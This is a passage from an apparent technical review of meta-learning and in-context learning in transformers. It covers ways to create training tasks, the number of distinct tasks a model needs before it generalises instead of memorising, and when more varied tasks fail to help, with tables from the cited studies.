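| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% | 11.3% |
| VSML | 79.0% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 24.1% | 17.5% |

Each figure is based on 768 predictions, so gaps of less than about five points may be noise. The transformer clearly beat gradient descent on clothing and on Japanese characters. But VSML, an earlier network designed to be symmetric under reordering of inputs and outputs, did at least as well as the transformer on every dataset. VSML's results also changed little with the number of training tasks. By training on millions of tasks, the transformer seems to learn roughly the symmetries that were built into VSML.

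Transfer to CIFAR-10 and house numbers was poor, probably because the distance between such photographs in raw pixels doesn't reliably measure how similar their contents are. Kirsch and colleagues then replaced the pixels with features from a network trained on ImageNet before applying the projection. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, although the meta-training tasks still came only from MNIST.

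Very large numbers of tasks make training harder. With 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST and uniformly random permutations, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches shortened this plateau and more tasks lengthened it, so a run with a fixed number of steps can have too many tasks. The most effective remedy was to use the same permutation for a fixed share of every batch. If that share is 90%, a model that recognises the digit but not the task has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its label, compared with 3.32 bits when all permutations are equally likely. Large random shifts of the labels similarly hurt MAML in pose prediction, and smaller shifts were easier to train on.

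Reordering is an easier way to produce more sequences. *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) starts from one dataset of input-output sequence pairs and treats each random ordering of the pairs as a task. These are not new tasks under the definition used here, because reordering doesn't change any of the right answers. A model can still ignore the earlier pairs and memorise the answers, especially when the dataset is small, so the method can also shuffle the labels.

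### Tasks from unlabelled images

A random projection still needs a labelled dataset to start from, but several years earlier two groups had found a way to do without one. In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah (2018) draw five random images from an unlabelled collection and number them 1 to 5 to make a 1-shot support set. An altered copy of each image, perhaps shifted or recoloured, keeps the original's number and serves as a query. If image 4 is an owl, the network has to match the altered owl to the original.

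The method assumes that the five images come from five different classes. With 1,200 equally common classes, as in Omniglot, this holds for 99.2% of tasks. With the 64 training classes of *mini*ImageNet, it holds for 85.2%, so in about one task in seven, images of the same class get different numbers.

*Assume, Augment and Learn* (Antoniou and Storkey, 2019) also allows several support images per class. It assigns labels at random, so class 2 might consist of a dog and a teapot. A meta-learner can cope with this because the labels only have to be consistent within one task.

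In both methods the images are real but the classes are invented. What keeps the classes relevant is the assumption that an altered picture still shows the same kind of thing, and nobody can check this without labels. Antoniou and Storkey explain that weak alterations make the task too easy, while strong ones can remove the features that define the class. Khodadadeh and colleagues measured the effect with MAML on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet tasks:

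| How the queries were made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no meta-training | 24.2% |
| exact copies of the support images | 26.5% |
| shifts and flips | 30.2% |
| shifts, flips and random conversion to grey | 32.8% |
| shifts, flips, rotations and colour changes | 35.1% |
| AutoAugment, a learned set of alterations | 39.9% |
| real labels (supervised MAML) | 46.8% |

Exact copies gave almost no improvement, because the loss then measures only whether the model can recognise the images it has just adapted to. The best unlabelled result is seven points below supervised MAML, but it uses AutoAugment, and Antoniou and Storkey object that AutoAugment's alterations were learned from a large labelled part of ImageNet. Without AutoAugment, the gap is nearly twelve points.

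On Omniglot, the accuracy lost by training without labels depended on the number of support examples. With one per class, the method reached 83.8% and supervised MAML reached 98.7%. With five per class, the method reached 95.4% and supervised MAML reached 98.8%. In the five-example case, the supervised run used 24,025 labels, while the unsupervised run used only the 25 in the test task.

### Invented classes for a transformer

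In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning*, Vettoruzzo, Vanschoren and colleagues (2024) train a transformer on invented classes. Their method, CAMeLU, picks five random images, treats each as its own class, and uses $K$ altered copies of each image as that class's support examples. It then puts the labelled support images and one query into a sequence whose order doesn't matter, with a learned placeholder standing in for the query's unknown label.

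The queries are different. At test time a query is another photograph of the same kind of thing, not a retouched copy of a support image. To imitate this, CAMeLU blends the altered copy $\tilde x$ with a random image $z$ from the collection:

$$x^{q} = \lambda z + (1-\lambda)\tilde x, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 0.5.$$

The mixed query keeps the label of $\tilde x$. A query that is 60% owl and 40% bus is labeled "owl", whereas MetaMix would also mix the labels. The limit on $\lambda$ keeps the label meaningful by ensuring that $\tilde x$ makes up the largest share of the query.

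Vettoruzzo and colleagues trained on ImageNet with the labels removed, leaving out the classes that *mini*ImageNet uses for validation and testing. For comparison, they retrained CAML, the supervised in-context learner from *Context-Aware Meta-Learning*, with the same architecture. On 5-way 1-shot tasks the results were:

| | *mini*ImageNet | CIFAR-FS | Birds | Aircraft | Plants and animals (Meta-iNat) |
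|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (CAML) | 81.8% | 59.4% | 54.6% | 28.9% | 50.9% |
| No labels, altered copies as queries | 78.2% | 64.3% | 62.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| No labels, blended queries (CAMeLU) | 76.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% | 33.2% | 57.3% |

Labels helped only on *mini*ImageNet, whose images are the most similar to the training data. On the other four datasets the invented classes did better, by up to 11 points on birds. Vettoruzzo and colleagues credit their way of making tasks, but blending explains little of the advantage over CAML, because plain altered copies already beat the supervised model on the same four datasets. Blending added 3.3 points on birds and about one point each on aircraft and Meta-iNat, but lowered the score by 1.7 points on *mini*ImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-FS.

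The method is also only partly unsupervised, because the transformer's inputs are features from a frozen network that was trained on ImageNet's labels. When Vettoruzzo and colleagues replaced that network with ones trained without labels, accuracy on birds fell from 65.5% to 44.4% or 36.9%, depending on the network. The comparison therefore shows that a transformer can do without labelled tasks if its features were learned from labels.

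The labelled features may also explain why supervised tasks did worse. The frozen network had already learned to separate the classes that CAML's tasks are drawn from, so those tasks may have been too easy to teach the transformer much. Adding two more labelled datasets to the training raised CAML's accuracy on birds from 54.6% to 56.9% but left CAMeLU's unchanged, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. CAML also learned more slowly. According to fitted curves, its accuracy on birds levelled off after 74 epochs of 500 tasks, and CAMeLU's after 28.

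### Many small collections instead of one large one

The same construction works on small datasets. Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, trained a similar transformer, GEOM, on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets from ten domains such as plants, vehicles and microscopy. Each run left out one domain and tested on it. GEOM used the labels, and GEOM-U ignored them and built its tasks as CAMeLU does. Braccaioli and colleagues compared GEOM-U with CAMeLU trained on ImageNet, but the comparison with their own supervised model is more surprising. These are accuracies on 5-way 5-shot tasks, averaged over the three datasets of the left-out domain:

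| Left-out domain | GEOM, with labels | GEOM-U, without labels | CAMeLU, ImageNet without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small animals | 62.0% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Plants | 55.8% | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| Plant diseases | 74.7% | 80.8% | 74.7% |
| Manufacturing | 72.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| Human actions | 60.7% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Printed characters | 32.1% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| Large animals | 70.9% | 82.1% | 93.4% |

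Training on the same images without their labels raised accuracy by 6 to 19 points in these domains. One reason may be that treating every image as its own class multiplies the number of classes by 40, from 4,080 to 163,200. Other results in the paper also suggest that this transformer needs more classes. Going from the smallest version of Meta-Album, with about 20 classes per dataset, to the middle version, with up to 706, raised the supervised model's accuracy on bird photographs from 62.2% to 88.9%. The largest version has several times as many images but hardly any additional classes, and it added only 1.5 points.

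Braccaioli and colleagues offer another explanation, that the tasks are harder because random images from a small dataset often belong to the same class and the model must treat them as different classes. With 20 classes of 40 images, at least two images share a class in about 41% of five-image tasks. Khodadadeh and colleagues had treated such collisions as errors and tried to keep them rare. The experiments don't separate the two explanations. As with CAMeLU, all the models relied on features that a network had learned from ImageNet's labels.

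That reliance also affects the comparison with CAMeLU, which beat GEOM-U by 11 points on large animals, the domain whose classes overlap most with ImageNet's. Braccaioli and colleagues write that this is the only domain where GEOM-U did worse, but in their detailed results it was also one to three points behind on two of the three human-action datasets and one of the three manufacturing datasets.

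### Tasks from a generator

For tables of numbers, models can be trained without any real examples. Kirsch and colleagues mention prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which are transformers that learned to handle small tables by training on synthetic problems. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues presented in 2022, extended the idea to larger tables. A simple generator could fill a table with random columns, combine some of them through a random formula, and label each row yes or no depending on whether the result exceeds a threshold. Each new formula would give a new task, so the supply would be unlimited.

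These tasks are relevant to real data only if the generator is designed to make them so. If the labels in real tables depend on a few columns in fairly smooth ways, a model learns something useful from a generator that favours such formulas, but learns only to look up rows it has already seen from one that assigns labels at random. Kirsch and colleagues transformed real datasets because they thought it was hard to generate tasks that are both diverse and structured like real ones. This may be easier for tables than for photographs, since no one knows a short formula for what a dog looks like.

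Invented tasks are also useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Each task is an environment to act in, and practice in a real one can be slow or expensive. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (Ferreira, 2025) describes a transformer that trains on randomly sampled synthetic data and then uses in-context learning to simulate several different environments, so agents can practise without touching the real ones. As with tables, the usefulness of the invented tasks depends on whether the random data behave enough like real environments. The dissertation also describes a neural network that learns to generate synthetic experience for one particular environment. Its data are more relevant to that environment, but the method loses the unlimited supply of different tasks that random sampling provides.

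## How many distinct tasks are needed before a model stops memorising them?

A task generator can also fix the number of distinct tasks and supply as many new examples of each as the model can use. Image benchmarks don't allow this experiment, because their tasks share classes and photographs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) did it with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a weight vector $w$ of eight numbers. Each example is a random input $x$, also eight numbers, with the label $y = w^\top x$ plus noise of variance 0.25.

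Raventós and colleagues drew $M$ weight vectors, one per task, from a standard normal distribution before training and used the same ones throughout. Each training sequence contained 16 new examples generated from one of these vectors, chosen at random, and a transformer predicted each label from the examples before it. Training used 128 million sequences, or 125,000 per task when there were 1,024 tasks. No sequence was repeated, so the model could memorise only the weight vectors. They tested it on newly drawn weight vectors.

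### Two predictors to compare with

For linear regression, the best possible predictor has an exact formula, both for the training tasks and for all tasks. If the $M$ training tasks were the only ones in existence, the best estimate of $w$ would be an average of their weight vectors, in which each counts according to how well it explains the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big).$$

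Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This memorising predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call dMMSE, uses the examples only to work out which stored task they come from. A transformer that behaves like this still uses the examples, so it shows learner overfitting, not memorisation overfitting.

If $w$ could be any vector from the normal distribution, the best estimate would be ridge regression on the examples in the sequence:

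$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs seen so far and $y$ lists their labels. The training tasks don't appear in this formula, so it works equally well on tasks old and new.

A case with one-number inputs shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks are $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, and a new task has $w = 1.8$. For simplicity, let every example be $x = 1$, $y = 1.8$. The two estimates of $w$ are:

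| Examples seen | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

On a new task, more examples make the memorising predictor more certain of the wrong task. On a training task, it is more accurate than ridge regression. After four examples with $x = 1$ and $y = 3$, it gives 3.00 and ridge regression gives 2.82.

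### Where the behaviour changes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer had nearly the same error as the memorising predictor. It did as well as possible on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, but its training loss was higher than the lowest it could have reached.

Raventós and colleagues then raised the batch size from 256 sequences to 512 and 1,024 without changing the number of training steps, which gave every task two or four times as many sequences. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) training tasks, the extra sequences pushed the transformer towards memorising. From $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks on, they moved its predictions closer to ridge regression, on training tasks and new tasks alike. This second result is unexpected because all the sequences come from the $M$ training tasks, and the memorising predictor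 has the lowest possible loss on them however large $M$ is. Doubling the number of steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer might just be a blurred version of the memorising predictor, unable to store so many vectors precisely. They replaced each stored vector in the memorising predictor with a cloud of possible vectors around it, as wide as was best for new tasks, and the transformer still beat this smoothed predictor. They also tested the transformer on weight vectors halfway between two training vectors (rescaled to a normal length), which lie far from anything in the training set. It did as badly there as the memorising predictor when trained on 32 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when trained on 32,768.

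Another possibility is that training stopped too soon. To check, they trained a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, for two million steps. With few tasks, it first approached ridge regression and later turned back towards memorising. The time before it turned back grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks about doubled it. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, it did not turn back within the run, and the threshold was the same as in runs a quarter as long. This is good evidence that the threshold isn't specific to one training length, though no finite run can show that the transformer would never turn back.

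The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions, at about 2,000 tasks per dimension. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for inputs with 8, 16 and 32 numbers. The number of tasks the memorising predictor needs grows much faster, because it works on a new task only if some training task lies close by. In $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest training task takes about $2^d$ times as many tasks, which is 256 times for $d = 8$ and four billion times for $d = 32$.

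### One task per dimension

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, set out to explain these findings with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Linear attention leaves out the step of ordinary attention that normalises the scores. In their version, the model computes the average of $y_i x_i$ over the examples in the sequence, which points roughly in the direction of $w$, and multiplies it by a matrix that it has learned from the training tasks. (A smaller term uses the average of $y_i^2$.)

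The number of tasks matters in relation to the dimension $d$, so Lu and colleagues define the ratio

$$\kappa = \frac{M}{d}.$$

With 50 tasks and inputs of 100 numbers, $\kappa = 0.5$. They measure memorisation by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks, which is zero for ridge regression. When the sequences are long and there are many of them, this gap becomes

$$g = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & \kappa < 1,\\[2mm] 0 & \kappa > 1, \end{cases}$$

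where $\rho$ is the noise variance and $c$ compares the number of training sequences, divided by $d^2$, with the sequence length divided by $d$. For $\rho = 0.01$ and $c = 0.2$, the second factor is 1.002, so it hardly matters. With $d = 100$, the gap is 0.75 for 25 tasks, 0.50 for 50 tasks, 0.10 for 90 tasks and zero from 100 tasks on. The labels have a variance of about 1, so a gap of 0.50 is large.

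The factor $1 - \kappa$ is the average fraction of a new weight vector's squared length that lies outside the span of the training weight vectors. Fifty training vectors span at most 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average half of a new vector's squared length lies outside their span. Training gives the matrix no information about those directions. Once there are as many tasks as dimensions, no direction is missing. Similarly, ordinary linear regression needs at least $d$ datapoints to determine $d$ coefficients, and here the tasks take the place of the datapoints.

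The sharp corner at $\kappa = 1$ appears only in the limit. With limited data, the gap shrinks gradually, in proportion to $1/\kappa$ once $\kappa$ is large. Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with ordinary attention, for $d = 20$, 40 and 80. The gap followed nearly the same curve in $\kappa$ for all three values of $d$, and approached zero slightly below $\kappa = 1$. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the transition stays at $\kappa = 1$ when the training tasks favour some directions over others.

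This is hard to square with the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. For eight-number inputs, $\kappa = 1$ means eight tasks, and their transformer needed at least 16,384. The two thresholds probably mark different events. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, point out that linear attention can't express the memorising predictor. Such a model has enough tasks to learn the general method once $\kappa$ reaches 1. A full transformer can learn that method and then abandon it for memorising, so the higher threshold is the number of tasks at which it no longer abandons the method. The transformers of Lu and colleagues could in principle have memorised too, but they were trained on a fixed set of at most 64,000 sequences, 2,000 times fewer than in the regression runs of Raventós and colleagues.

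### Too little space or too little time?

Limited capacity could explain why a transformer fails to memorise 32,768 weight vectors when doing so would lower its loss, but the evidence is mixed. The larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues has twice the layers and twice the width of the smaller one, so about eight times as many weights, and its threshold is about eight times as high. Making the smaller network deeper or wider also raised its threshold. But widening the larger network did not, and a rough count is evidence against a shortage of space. At the threshold, the training tasks amount to between 130,000 and 260,000 numbers, and a network of the larger size has around 1.5 million weights.

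Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, attribute the threshold to differences in learning speed. Their experiment uses $M$ random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A sequence shows 100 of them with their labels and then repeats one without its label. The network can find the earlier copy and read off its label, or it can store all the labels in its weights, which is a case of memorisation overfitting. Nguyen and Reddy count each vector with its label as a task, but it is closer to a datapoint, because it determines only one answer.

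A one-layer transformer stored the labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 vectors and looked them up in the sequence when there were far more. Near 10,000, it did one or the other depending on the random seed. To find out why, Nguyen and Reddy built a simpler model that adds up the outputs of two separate parts. One part sees only the final vector, so it can only memorise. The other compares the final vector with the earlier ones, so it can only look up. They compete in the following way:

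1. Looking up starts slowly and then improves abruptly. How long this takes depends on the sequence length and the initial weights, but not on $M$.
2. Memorising takes longer the more vectors there are. Its duration grew in proportion to $M^{0.7}$, so ten times as many vectors take five times as long.
3. Both parts learn from the remaining loss. If memorising finishes first, almost no loss is left, and the network never learns to look up.

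The threshold is therefore the $M$ at which memorising takes as long as learning to look up. The best evidence against a capacity limit is that the memorising part, trained alone, could fit as many as 50,000 vectors, five times the threshold. Because the time to learn to look up is proportional to the sequence length, the threshold should also grow as the length to the power $1/0.7 = 1.43$, which a capacity limit doesn't obviously imply. The measured power in the one-layer transformer was 1.41. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity may still matter in other settings.

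### Does memorising ever stop?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the claim that a transformer above the threshold keeps moving towards the general solution. They treat it as a blend of the memorising and the generalising predictor, with log odds in favour of memorising of

$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(M) - \Delta C(M),$$

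where $t$ is the number of training steps. $\Delta L$ is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss, and $\Delta C$ is the additional complexity of memorising. They estimate complexity from the size of a compressed program for each predictor, and the program for memorising has to contain all the training tasks. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and an exponent inside $\Delta C$, come from fitting the formula to trained transformers. In regression, the fitted formula then accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions.

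Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalises. The other term grows with $t$, so memorising eventually wins. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the time of the switch:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\Delta C(M)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity difference would make the switch take four times as long. More tasks also shrink $\Delta L$, because the two predictors become more alike. With enough tasks, the switch might come so late that no realistic run would reach it. On this view, a threshold is only the number of tasks at which the switch comes after training ends.

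The evidence against Raventós and colleagues, who found that the distance between the transformer's predictions and ridge regression shrank, depends on a different measure. Wurgaft and colleagues compare that distance with the distance to the memorising predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two predictors are 0.45 apart, and the transformer goes from 0.10 to 0.08 away from ridge regression and from 0.50 to 0.40 away from memorising. It is now closer to both, but on their scale, where 0 is ridge regression and 1 is memorising, it has moved from 0.06 to 0.14. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern in runs of 100,000 steps and expect the distance to ridge regression to grow eventually.

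This doesn't refute the original finding. The runs Wurgaft and colleagues single out had 256 and 512 tasks, below even the smaller transformer's threshold of at least 2,048. Raventós and colleagues also found that models trained on fewer tasks than the threshold eventually memorised them. The comparison isn't exact, because Wurgaft and colleagues used less noise and longer sequences, which may have lowered the threshold. A decisive test would need tens of thousands of tasks and very long runs.

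Both groups infer what a transformer has learned from its predictions, which can mislead. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two weights and the single observation that $x = (1, 1)$ has the label 1. Depending on the assumptions, either both weights are probably about a half, or one is probably zero but it is unclear which. Both cases give the same average prediction for every new input. To tell such cases apart, they let the transformer continue a sequence by itself, fit a regression to the result, and repeat this many times. The fitted weight vectors show which tasks the transformer treats as possible. The threshold and the temporary generalisation below it also appeared in these vectors, so neither is a by-product of comparing predictions.

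### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two explanations. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes that jump between ten states, where the probability of each jump depends only on the current state. A two-layer transformer sees a sequence from one of $M$ chains and predicts the next state. It can generalise by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, or memorise by identifying the chain and recalling its probabilities. It behaved in three ways:

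| Number of chains | What the transformer does |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | memorises, without first learning to generalise well |
| about 94 to about 7,000 | generalises, then switches to memorising |
| above about 7,000 | generalises and does not switch |

The lower threshold depends on how fast the network learns to generalise relative to how fast it memorises, as Nguyen and Reddy had argued. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the generalising circuit without changing the network, the threshold doubled. When they instead sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold.

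The upper threshold can only be estimated, because near it the switch takes too long to observe. With $M$ chains, the time that the transformer spends generalising grew roughly as $1/(7000 - M)^2$, which puts the threshold near 7,000. By this formula, generalisation would last 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. Extrapolating instead from the share of chains that the network had memorised put the threshold at about 5,000. The threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, it was limited by the part that turns the identity of a chain into its probabilities, and removing one layer from that part cut the threshold to a tenth.

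The earlier results fit this two-threshold picture if the threshold in the regression experiments is the upper one. Wurgaft and colleagues observed memorising gain on generalising as training goes on, which would happen between the two thresholds. Raventós and colleagues found that more data helps generalisation, which would happen above the upper one. This is only a plausible reading, because no one has located both thresholds in the regression problem. The picture also implies that below the upper threshold, stopping training early can preserve a general solution that more training would destroy.

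### Memorising a rule instead of a datapoint

A classifier that memorises a photograph's label stores one answer, but a transformer that memorises a weight vector stores a rule that answers every input for one task. More examples per task can therefore make the model worse on new tasks. Each new sequence from a training task gives the model more information about that task's rule, unlike a repeated datapoint in ordinary training. With unlimited sequences, the best possible predictor for the training tasks is one that has memorised them. In the generalisation bounds, the example gap is then close to zero and the task gap remains.

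A finite set of rules can be enough for a model to learn an infinite family of them. Two exact points determine a line, and so all the other points on it, as long as the learner considers only lines. Similarly, a single formula, ridge regression, solves every task in the family, and a learner inclined towards simple formulas can find it from a limited number of tasks. Lu and colleagues note that the memorising predictor instead works like a kernel smoother, which averages over stored points near the new one. Such methods need exponentially more points as the dimension grows. The analogy between tasks and datapoints holds up well here, since in both cases the number needed depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the size of the family.

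In Turnbull and Simon's account, a model that generalises has not yet finished memorising its training tasks. They studied kernel regression, which compares each new input with the training inputs through a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't learn new features. With 16 training tasks, it learned the average task first, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the memorising predictor. The first two stages use only the mean and covariance of the training tasks. Memorising also requires the finer statistics that distinguish these 16 tasks from a normal distribution, which the method learns last.

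### What the threshold implies for augmented tasks

If a model has to see some minimum number of tasks before it generalises, creating more tasks through augmentation should help it reach that number. The regression experiments don't test this, because all their training tasks were independent draws. Kirsch and colleagues' experiments with transformed digits come closer, because their transformer learned to generalise even though every task derived from one dataset. So augmentation can supply enough tasks for a model to generalise, at least when the transformations are as varied as random projections.

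Turnbull and Simon come closest to a controlled test. They kept the number of training tasks fixed and removed the finer statistics from the set, which substantially delayed memorising in transformers. They conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". This slightly overstates the case, since a larger random sample is also closer to Gaussian, which is presumably why more tasks help. But their result suggests judging an augmentation by whether it brings the training tasks closer to the true distribution, rather than by how many tasks it adds.

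For the regression problem, one can work out what some augmentations would do, although none of these experiments tried them:

- **Flipping the sign of every label in a sequence** turns the task $w$ into $-w$. Adding all the flipped tasks makes the average task exactly zero and removes any lopsidedness from the set, as in a normal distribution.
- **Rotating all the inputs of a sequence in the same way** turns $w$ into a rotated copy with the same length, and the labels remain correct. The true distribution favours no direction, so this is an exact symmetry. With unlimited rotations, the only thing left to memorise is the $M$ lengths, which would help very little. The number of original tasks needed should therefore fall sharply.
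- **Mixing two tasks half and half**, with the same inputs for both, gives the task $(w_1 + w_2)/2$. The mixtures are closer to a normal distribution in shape: relative to their spread, the fourth-order deviation is half as large. But their weights have only half the variance, so the model would train on tasks that are too small unless someone rescales them.

Rotation also spreads the tasks over every direction. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) argues that this is a separate kind of diversity from the number of tasks.

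The threshold is also a reason to be careful with augmentation that adds examples but no tasks. Below the threshold, more sequences from the same tasks moved the transformer away from ridge regression and made it worse on new tasks. Cropped or tilted copies of the photographs in a fixed set of tasks could have the same effect on a model with enough capacity to memorise them. The required number of tasks may also rise with the size of the model, as it did in the comparison with the smaller regression transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more, so an augmentation that is sufficient for a small network may not be for a larger one.

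## When does a more varied set of tasks fail to help?

Rotating classes, mixing tasks and generating new tasks are all meant to improve a meta-learner by making its training tasks more varied. Several studies on ordinary benchmarks found no benefit from more varied tasks, and some found harm. "Varied" can mean that the tasks are numerous and distinct or that they differ widely from one another, and the findings conflict much less when these two meanings are separated.

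### What 7.6 million tasks are worth

The 64 training classes of CIFAR-FS or *mini*ImageNet make 7,624,512 groups of five, but the groups overlap. Two groups picked at random share at least one class 34% of the time. Suppose that each class has its own difficulty, with variance $s^2$ between classes, and that a task's loss is the average difficulty of its five classes. The average loss over all 7.6 million tasks is then the average difficulty of the 64 classes, which has variance $s^2/64$. If no two tasks shared a class, the average loss over $n$ tasks would have variance $s^2/(5n)$. The two variances are equal at $n = 12.8$, so in this simple model all 7.6 million tasks contain no more information about new classes than 13 independent tasks.

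Ni and colleagues happened to test this when they cut CIFAR-FS to 13 fixed groups that still used every class. In the simple model the cut should cost nothing, but it cost 3.5 points. They repeated the test on *mini*ImageNet, with these accuracies on 5-way 1-shot tasks:

| | All groups | 13 groups | Five query images per class | Five support images per class | Noise as support images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
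| R2-D2, 4 layers | 55.9% | 53.3% | 49.9% | 55.1% | 42.1% |
| R2-D2, 12 layers | 60.5% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 58.8% | 43.8% |
| Prototypical network, 12 layers | 57.5% | 51.9% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 43.4% |

The simple model leaves out the contrasts between classes, and training on fixed groups covers only a few of them. The 64 classes form 2,016 pairs, of which 13 groups contain only 130. Prototypical networks lost the most from the cut to fixed groups, 5.6 points here and 9.2 points with five support images per class. As on CIFAR-FS, the cut still did less damage than a shortage of query photographs.

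As on CIFAR-FS, the most damaging change in every row was to replace the support images with noise.

### Samplers that repeat tasks or spread them out

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, left the data alone and changed how training picks its tasks. They trained six meta-learning methods on Omniglot, *mini*ImageNet, the larger *tiered*ImageNet and Meta-Dataset, using eight rules for picking tasks, which they call samplers. The usual rule, the uniform sampler, picks classes at random for every task. These are five of the others:

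- One task for the whole of training, with new photographs each time.
- One batch of tasks, repeated in every training step.
- A new task at each step, with copies of it filling the batch.
- Half of each batch from the hardest tasks seen so far, and half at random.
- Tasks whose classes look as unlike each other as possible. A determinantal point process, a random rule that favours dissimilar items, picks the classes.

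To score a sampler's diversity, they represent classes as embedding vectors and compute the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. Two vectors of length 1 span a parallelogram whose squared area is 1 if the vectors are at right angles, 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart and 0 if they are identical. They apply the same measure to the classes in a task, the tasks in a batch and the batches themselves, and scale the result so that the uniform sampler scores 1.

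The next table gives the scores on Omniglot and accuracies on 5-way 1-shot *mini*ImageNet tasks. MetaOptNet fits a support vector machine to the embeddings of the support images, and CNAPs sets some of its network's parameters from the support set.

| Sampler | Diversity score | MAML | Prototypical network | MetaOptNet | CNAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 48.9% | 48.6% | 55.0% | 64.5% |
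| One task throughout | 0.00 | 36.7% | 37.8% | 36.6% | 46.5% |
| One batch repeated | 0.00 | 48.8% | 47.3% | 53.5% | 60.9% |
| One new task per batch, copied | about 0 | 48.2% | 47.7% | 50.6% | 64.1% |
| Hardest tasks | 1.69 | 48.3% | 47.5% | 47.1% | 59.6% |
| Most dissimilar classes | 12.86 | 48.1% | 47.2% | 52.7% | 63.3% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a tiny fragment of the data can match one trained on all of it, and they question whether better models need more tasks. Their best evidence is the repeated batch, but it covers more classes than its score of zero suggests. The score is zero only because every batch is the same. For most methods, a batch holds 32 tasks with 160 places for classes, and a random batch includes about 59 of the 64 classes on average. CNAPs used batches of 16 tasks, which cover about 47 classes, and it lost 3.6 points on this benchmark,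 more than any other method. The larger loss is consistent with the smaller number of classes, although CNAPs also differs from the other methods in other respects.

On Meta-Dataset, the repeated batch holds 16 tasks, which cover at most 80 of several thousand training classes. On traffic signs and MSCOCO, the two datasets reserved for testing, five of the six methods lost 0.9 to 13 points of accuracy with the repeated batch. MAML was the exception, but it scored only 23% to 26% with either sampler, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. On *mini*ImageNet, training on a single task was 9 to 18 points worse than uniform sampling for all six methods. Too few tasks clearly hurt, but a few dozen are nearly enough on a benchmark with only 64 training classes.

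Kumar and colleagues also trained with one new task per step and no copies of it, which gives the same number of distinct tasks but far fewer photographs. Removing the copies lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 41.8% for MAML and from 64.1% to 45.5% for CNAPs. Longer training without copies brought prototypical networks level with the uniform sampler (48.6%) but left CNAPs at 54.0%. The number of photographs mattered a great deal, as it did in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

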